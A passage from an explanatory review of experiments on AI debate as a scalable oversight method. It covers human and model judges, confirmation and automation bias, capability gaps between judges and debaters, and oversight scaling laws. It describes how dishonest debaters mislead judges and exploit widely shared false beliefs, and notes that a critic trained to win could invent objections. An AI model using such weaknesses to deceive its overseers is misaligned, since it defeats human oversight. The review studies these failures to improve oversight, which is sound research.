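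| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from 19 practised participants | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 21 trained and selected workers | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no help |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is what the comparison group had. In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges in that group already had quotations from both sides and some time with the story, so the arguments could help only by adding to that evidence. In the later studies, judges of debates had the arguments and both sides' evidence, while the comparison group had one side's evidence or none. The results are therefore compatible. Evidence chosen by two opposing sides helps a judge who can't read the story, but nobody has shown that the arguments help a person who already has that evidence. Neither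 Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues had a group of human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

The number of turns probably matters less. Adding rebuttals made no difference in the second study by Parrish and colleagues, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that open-ended debates keep debaters honest, because the judge can always ask for another round in which the opponent can expose a lie. That may have helped in their study, but judges in the study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy with debates fixed at three rounds.

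Letting judges ask questions doesn't explain the gap either. Khan and colleagues found that judges who questioned the debaters were just as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript.

Time and practice are harder to rule out. The online workers typically answered in under a minute, while judges in Khan and colleagues' study averaged at least nine minutes per judgement (over a thousand hours for 6,476 judgements). Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate and held regular meetings to discuss what had gone wrong. But Parrish and colleagues' second study used selected judges who had five minutes per judgement and found no benefit, so extra time is not enough by itself.

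The debaters' skill clearly matters, and in these studies much of that skill was finding the right passage. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a line from the story that would have settled the question.

### Facts or reasoning?

Experiments that hide the story test judges who lack information more than judges who can't follow the reasoning. A critic can therefore object that the results show only that judges do better with more information, and that almost any method of providing it would help them.

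There is good evidence that quotations account for much of the judges' accuracy. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. With an AI judge, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and rose well above its usual level when they removed the arguments. The arguments apparently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

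But the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. The debates helped because each debater had an opponent who could choose passages that the debater would rather leave out. An opponent also makes unsupported claims more credible, as in the example of the bounty hunters, because the opponent could use a quotation to refute a false claim.

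This answers part of the objection. Debate can make up for missing information when the decisive facts fit into short passages and the judge can verify them. Khan and colleagues accept that without verification, the dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. They expect debates in other fields to need their own forms of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and they warn that a model may have learned things in training that it can't cite. Michael and colleagues share Barnes and Christiano's worry that expert intuition may rest on many examples, with no short passage to support it.

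Even within these stories, debate had trouble when the evidence was spread out. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that led to a wrong verdict. The researchers had already removed the most contentious questions by keeping only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Parrish and colleagues, who filtered less, noticed that the two sides seemed much more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, than on questions of fact.

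The design also makes the judge's task unusually easy in other ways. The stories need no specialist knowledge, so a judge who sees the right passage can usually understand it. Hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story before the debate, or a reason to want one answer to be true. In the more recent study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people judged debates on topics they already had beliefs about.

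## How prior beliefs and trust in AI affect human verdicts

People who supervise an AI system in practice will often have a view on the question before the debate begins. They will probably also have a view of the AI, for instance that it knows far more than they do. The first can cause *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to undervalue information that conflicts with it. The second can cause *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to overlook signs that it isn't. Either bias could make a judge's errors systematic by repeatedly pushing the judge in the same direction.

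### How beliefs colour an argument

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how much they agreed with eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate the quality of one argument for each claim. Some arguments were sound summaries from an educational website, while others contradicted themselves or merely appealed to authority. People could tell the good arguments from the bad, but their ratings depended more on how much they agreed with the conclusion than on the quality of the argument.

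*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 112 Americans rated the quality of arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Ratings rose by 1.2 points from the strongest disbelief in the conclusion to the strongest belief. On those averages, a committed partisan would rate a self-contradictory argument for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. The partisan would still rate good arguments above bad ones for the same side, because beliefs shifted the ratings of both by about the same amount.

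This isn't necessarily irrational, because a judge can reason correctly from a bad starting point. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 10%, and the debate multiplies the odds of that answer by four. The judge ends at 31% and rewards the wrong debater. A judge who started at 50% and updated by the same factor would end at 80%.

Political claims have no answer key, and rating one argument is easier than deciding between two debaters who attack each other. Arguments can also change people's opinions, and debate works only if those changes favour the truth. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2026 study of AI-written arguments, found that people judged a statement more plausible after an argument for it and less plausible after an argument against it, even on matters of common sense.

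### Judges with opposite views of COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, a subject that divides people. They screened 650 volunteers and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both had reference sources to cite, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a single verdict, which was correct in about half the sessions. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

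| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper reports that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate (71.1%) than after consultancy (55.9%). About half of that gap exists because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Sceptical judges also improved after consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap between their debate and consultancy results was not statistically significant.

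Consultancy did harm when the consultant was wrong. When a judge had the right answer and a consultant argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges kept it in 40% of these sessions and sceptical judges in 61%. Perhaps people who distrust health authorities also distrust chatbots, but we can't tell from the study. Hearing an opponent helped mainstream judges a lot. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

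The study is a weaker test of wrong beliefs than it appears. Before the sessions, the sceptical judges were only about two points behind the mainstream ones in debate and four in consultancy, so a person's general view of the pandemic hardly predicted whether they got a specific claim right. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who doubts masks altogether may accept this more readily than someone who trusts them.

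Judges who were both wrong and confident are a better test. Debate with cited sources corrected a third of the wrong verdicts that judges had initially given with at least 70% confidence, and 62% of those given with less than 40% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, although the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, giving it each person's profile, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these profiles, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a profile, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

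The researchers see promise in such judges for supervising AI, but GPT-4o was judging copies of itself on a subject its training data covers, so it may have known many of the answers. The profiles also didn't bring its verdicts after debate closer to those of the human judges. It agreed with them on 66.1% of claims with the profiles and 67.9% without them. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. A model like this might be a useful judge in its own right, but it would be poor at predicting human verdicts, which is the model's role in the 2018 proposal.

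### When people know the AI is usually right

Judges have no reason to trust a consultant that is wrong half the time, but the systems that real supervisors check are right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had been told that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

They first re-examined a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. The transcripts cast doubt on that explanation, at least on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. In a replication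 with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and would have to guess the rest, while the model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows and 70% of those they don't. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the strategy does no better than accepting all the model's answers.

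The evidence for this is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern. On the QuALITY stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to draw on and too little time to read the whole text, longer conversations were no worse than short ones.

The first new experiment therefore used questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answers. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate.

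After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Reading both arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved. It did help when the model's answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Reading both sides also made people more cautious. Participants who had seen the arguments moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for those who hadn't. For someone starting at 50%, those shifts lead to 74% and 83%. The model was right three times out of four, so trusting it less made people's estimates less accurate. Those who had read the arguments did about 14% worse on the Brier score, which squares the distance between each stated probability and the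 truth.

In 72 conversations, the participant got the answer right although the model had got it wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model happened to argue for the right answer in the conversation. In another 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions may not work on a more capable model that stays consistent.

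### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave participants more time and let them check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without chatbots. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

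The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people researched the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but with a group this small, those scores may be due more to the two people than to the method.

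Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in the second wave of the experiment, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, quotes participants' explanations. Several had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and concluded that it must be right. One who couldn't follow the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

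Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence that an AI is right only if the search would have found one. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes half of its errors without raising false alarms. A search that finds nothing should raise confidence to 86%. If the search exposes only one error in ten, confidence should rise to just 77%. Many participants seem to have treated weak searches like the second as if they were as strong as the first.

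However, the experiment did not isolate confirmation bias. Nobody in the main groups researched a question before seeing GPT-4's answer, and the questions were hard enough that an open-minded researcher could also get them wrong. Part of the rise may have been sensible, because participants who had trusted GPT-4 too little at first had reason to move towards its answer. They also moved less towards it when it was wrong than when it was right.

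None of this was a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues caution that stronger methods might hold up better. But they describe how the problem could arise in a debate. A judge who knows or can guess which answer the AI would give on its own may lean towards that answer before either debater speaks. In their example, a judge must decide whether a model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The model is usually right about other things, and the judge's employer would like the answer to be yes. Hiding which side the model favours wouldn't stop the judge from guessing.

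### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

The largest of the three studies comes closest to testing whether debate corrects a false belief. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to pick the second statement, which is false. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs in each experiment.

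Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant. They could not look anything up.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
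| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last two rows give accuracy after the debate but before the discussion. Only the first gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The group of 92 people behind the 16-point headline gain began at an unusually low 41.3% accuracy. The other groups had the same design and began at 50% to 52%. Balancing the general beliefs kept accuracy near chance, but it doesn't explain this group's lower start. Part of its rise may therefore be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Across the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so about 10 points is probably a fairer estimate of debate's effect.

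The changes of mind are stronger evidence for debate than the final scores. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. People in the consultancy group changed their minds more often, but at similar rates in both directions, with 16 of 39 corrected and 18 of 41 misled. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a gap small enough to be chance with this many people.

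Among judges with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, but they still rewarded the wrong debater more often than not. Such judges did not exceed 48% after a debate in any of the experiments, whereas judges with a true general belief went from 62% to 70% in the first group. If training used these verdicts without adjustment, the dishonest debater would do best on topics that most people misunderstand. Rewarding debaters for how far they move the judge, instead of for the final verdict, might reduce this problem, but none of the three studies tried it.

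Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Their evidence is the third row of the table, where people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same technology. These readers' accuracy afterwards, 58.4%, was not significantly above chance. The researchers point out that it was close to the first group's 57.6%, but the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the two results could differ a lot.

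The task favoured the honest side in one respect. The researchers required the dishonest debater to defend the false general belief, so in one debate it had to argue that reliable supersonic passenger aircraft did not exist. Its opponent pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A dishonest debater free to choose its own claim would surely choose a subtler one. The debaters also followed prompts and had not been trained to win. The researchers acknowledge that the results show how judges handle typical arguments rather than the most misleading ones a debater could find.

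But the judges had no verified quotations to rely on, unlike the judges in the story experiments. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe about it. That may be why accuracy stayed so far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported.

Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of these questions correctly without any debate. A person who asked it and accepted its answers would have beaten the debate judges by a wide margin. But that person would be relying on the model's honesty, and debate is supposed to work even when models are dishonest. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than people who were just given a frontier model's answer and reasons.

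### Voting and discussion

Combining people's answers by vote gave the highest human accuracy in the study. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72 after the debate, which is weak evidence that weighting by confidence helps.

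Jury theory predicts most of the weighted vote's advantage over single judges. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority should be right about 63% of the time. The vote did not help where a false belief was common. After the debate, it was right 86% of the time when most of a group held the true general belief, but 44% of the time when most held the false one.

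Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person exchanged short messages with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both experiments.

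### Models as judges of the same debates

Weaker AI models gained less from these debates than people did. Five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debates, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%.

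To create model judges that started out wrong, the researchers told some copies to hold the false general belief and others the true one. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for copies with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for copies with the false one. Neither change was significant on its own, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 4% to 20% when it started with the false belief.

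It is hard to know what these AI judges show about belief because, unlike human judges with false beliefs, they were playing a part. They were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that didn't change its mind may have been stubborn, or it may have been following the first instruction.

The panels of models are more informative because they show what happens when judges share their weaknesses. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the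 judges' confidence, so pressure to join the majority may be the whole explanation. Forcing the panel to agree cut accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, and lone dissenters were now more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers had also given each judge in these panels a different demographic profile, so the benefit could have come from the profiles, the models or both.

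### Is a confident judge a reliable one?

Training only on confident verdicts helps if confident verdicts are more likely to be correct. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence after a debate at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only slightly, to 75%, and left only 28% of the verdicts.

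Rahman and colleagues also found that judges' confidence was much more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only slightly more accurate than answering 50% every time. The judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Overconfidence was worst among judges who were more than 80% sure.

Judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy slipped. Group discussion had a similar effect, as did online research in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues when GPT-4 was wrong. Low confidence beforehand may be a more useful sign, since Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected unsure judges more often than confident ones. Carro and colleagues found a difference in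 the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance.

In the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges' confidence was a far better guide to whether they were right. Those judges could see verified quotes from the text, so they often had good reason to be sure. Judges who can't check the facts may be sure only because one side agrees with what they already believe.

Discarding low-confidence verdicts would remove some of the guesses but leave many of the mistakes that come from a shared false belief, which are the ones a trained debater could exploit. People with a false general belief about the technology felt about as sure of their verdicts as people with a true one. After reading a debate, the first group reported an average confidence of 70 and was right 44% of the time, while the second reported 66 and was right 70% of the time. In the larger pool of judges behind the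 group votes, those with a false belief reported an average of 66 and those with a true one 69.

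## How far a judge can lag behind the debaters

Well-meaning judges who have all the facts may still reason less well than the debaters. Researchers can't easily vary this gap with human judges, because they would have to recruit people at several levels of skill for every subject. AI models come in many sizes, so most of the evidence comes from weaker models judging stronger ones.

### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

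Model judges make very large experiments possible. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used about five million model calls, far more than researchers could ask of people. But model judges have several weaknesses as evidence about people. Kenton and colleagues note in their 2026 study that its judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, so people judging superhuman AI may fail in different ways. A small model may also reason too poorly to follow any argument. And developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, which may make them better at answering alone than at judging a debate. Carro and colleagues found that, on the same material, debates helped people but mostly did not help weaker models.

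Experiments with model judges can show how debate depends on the judge's ability, but not where human judges fall in that range of ability. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that experiments with people are needed to find out whether they are above that level.

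### Four judges of different strength

In the 2024 study, copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds before four judges: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The debates covered nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The ninth task's questions included images, so only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge them.

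Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all three kinds of task, but they did not always do better than when they answered alone, which was the harder test. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the five tasks without hidden material, whether debate helped depended on the judge.

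| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The one favourable result is weak evidence, because a *p*-value of 0.037 is not very surprising among several comparisons. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate had a small benefit or none on these tasks.

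They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about short logic puzzles with invented premises, such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Debate had narrowed the question to a small point, as it is meant to, but the judge got that point wrong. The other 12 debates came from a test of common misconceptions, and the mistakes in them were more varied. Half of them involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

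The results were more encouraging when the stronger model argued for its own choice of answer, as a model usually would in actual training. On the tasks without hidden material, that choice was right 84% of the time. When it was wrong, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it than if a consultant presented it unopposed. However, judges were also somewhat less likely to accept the model's answer in debate when it was right.

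### Why a middling gap might be best

The table suggests that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. A judge with no relevant ability can only guess which debater to believe, so on a question with two options they would be right half the time with or without debate. A judge as able as the debaters can already answer about as well as they can, so debate has little to add. If debate helps at all, it should help most somewhere between these extremes.

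The argument doesn't guarantee that debate helps judges of middling ability, and it doesn't distinguish between a lack of benefit for weak judges, which is dangerous, and for strong ones, which isn't. A weak judge that gains nothing from debate is still guessing, so training would reward the debaters almost at random, while a strong judge may be right almost every time without debate's help. For oversight, the main question is how far a judge's ability can fall before the rewards become nearly random.

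### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn this question into a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, and they give each model a rating in each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_S − *E*_O)/400)),

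where *E*_O is the overseer's rating and *E*_S the rating of the system it oversees. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. To connect them with general ability, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps.

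In Engels and colleagues' version of debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the right answer. On a set of 20 questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at defeating the judge. The pattern was similar on two other sets of 20 questions, but on a fourth set neither skill changed much. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could stay effective against very persuasive debaters. The result also suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

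The line for debaters is flat because the same model argues both sides, so when it improves, the honest and dishonest sides both get stronger. But the honest side gained more in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in their 2024 study, mostly on tasks with a hidden text.

Engels and colleagues then estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability. The overseer can close the gap in stages, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next supervisor. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each would both succeed 64% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate. For the other three games, which include finding malicious code and stopping a simulated escape, the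 estimates range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin wins 50% of debates, while an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% estimate for debate is therefore barely better than chance, and it settles at about 50% as the gap widens further. It is also extrapolated from smaller gaps, since the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 points on Chatbot Arena and so were at most 274 points apart. The estimate assumes that straight lines continue beyond the data, and each line for debate is based on only 20 questions.

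### A critic for code and logic puzzles

A study by Elasky and colleagues looks more closely at how the judge uses the debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge, and the researchers can check every verdict by running the code against tests or comparing the puzzle answer with the correct one. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

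The study scores judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

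Debate clearly helped in three of the five model pairings. The gains below are in hundredths of macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
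| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about equally often with both. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, where approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. The critic's effect also depended on the judge's initial leaning. After reading the critic's first message, the Qwen judge approved 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than when it saw the solution alone. Opus 4.5, which had initially rejected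 too many correct solutions, approved 33 points more of them after reading the critic's message, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

Nearly all the benefit came from that first message. In the three pairings that benefited, removing the later speeches left the verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues (2024) similarly found that one round worked as well as three. These results fit poorly with the theory, in which debate needs many rounds to narrow a large question. Perhaps a single objection is enough when the whole answer is one program or one grid. More rounds may matter in other conditions, since Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that an extra round helped a deliberately weakened judge during training.

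The size of the first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included an instruction to be sceptical of the proposer, which lowered the Qwen judge's score when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 but remained significant.

### Checking a critique or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must verify the critic's objection by testing it on the problem itself. A judge who instead treats the objection as testimony summarises what each side said and decides whom to trust, which is hard when both sound equally expert.

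*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a judge that couldn't write a correct program itself but rejected a faulty one after hearing from a critic. The program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points. Each point has a "subtree" made up of itself and everything below it. The sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number *s*, and the program treated the task as impossible only when *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which happens when all the other points hang directly from the top one. With three points, the top subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1, for a total of 5, so *s* = 3 is impossible, but the program accepts it. The judge worked through the claim and the counterexample,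 then rejected the program.

In the second example, a program incorrectly printed 4 when *n* was 0. The critic pointed out the error and gave the judge, gpt-oss-20B, everything it needed to reach the right verdict. But the judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the code handling this case separately, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

The second example also shows why verification is hard to measure. The judge's table looked like checking, and so did the sample cases that the first judge retraced before approving the faulty program. The table of percentages is based on reviews of what judges wrote, and a written check may not be what decided the verdict. Each percentage is also uncertain by roughly 10 to 13 points, though that is too little to explain the drop from 82% to 31%.

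In the successful pairings, the judges' scores with a critic present came within three points of the critics' own scores. Judges could get this result by checking every objection or by simply copying the critic. Copying would have done little harm here because nobody had trained the critics to win. A critic rewarded for winning would have a reason to invent objections, and a judge that copied it would reward it for doing so.

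The explanation also rests on only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so even a judge that checked carefully might have gained nothing. To separate the conditions, a study would have to pair a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a critic no better than the judge with a judge that does.

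### Is the middle really best?

An extra experiment by Elasky and colleagues provides the clearest support for the upper half of the middling-gap hypothesis. They reused the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself.

| Judge | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |

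Closing the gap between the judge and the debaters made debate less useful, as the hypothesis predicts, but only because the stronger judge needed less help. With a critic, the smaller judge did about as well as the larger one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, provide evidence about the lower half. They used graduate- and expert-level questions that stronger models often get wrong, and kept 620 on which two stronger models disagreed and one was right. Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, read five-turn debates.

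On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after a debate. The debates helped by shortening the list of answers. Unaided judges had to choose from all the options, while the debates presented just two, one of them correct, so picking at random would be right 50% of the time. The exchange itself seems to have made the judges less accurate, since they were right 57.0% of the time when they read separate arguments from the two models, which had not seen each other's work.

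Gemma-3-4B judged correctly between 41% and 52% of the time in every debate condition. GPT-4o-mini reached 64–69% in three conditions, but only 33–35% on the hardest questions, which came from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. If it nearly always chose one of the two debated answers, as Jiang and colleagues expect judges to do, the wrong side won about two-thirds of those debates. A debater trained on such verdicts would learn to defend wrong answers.

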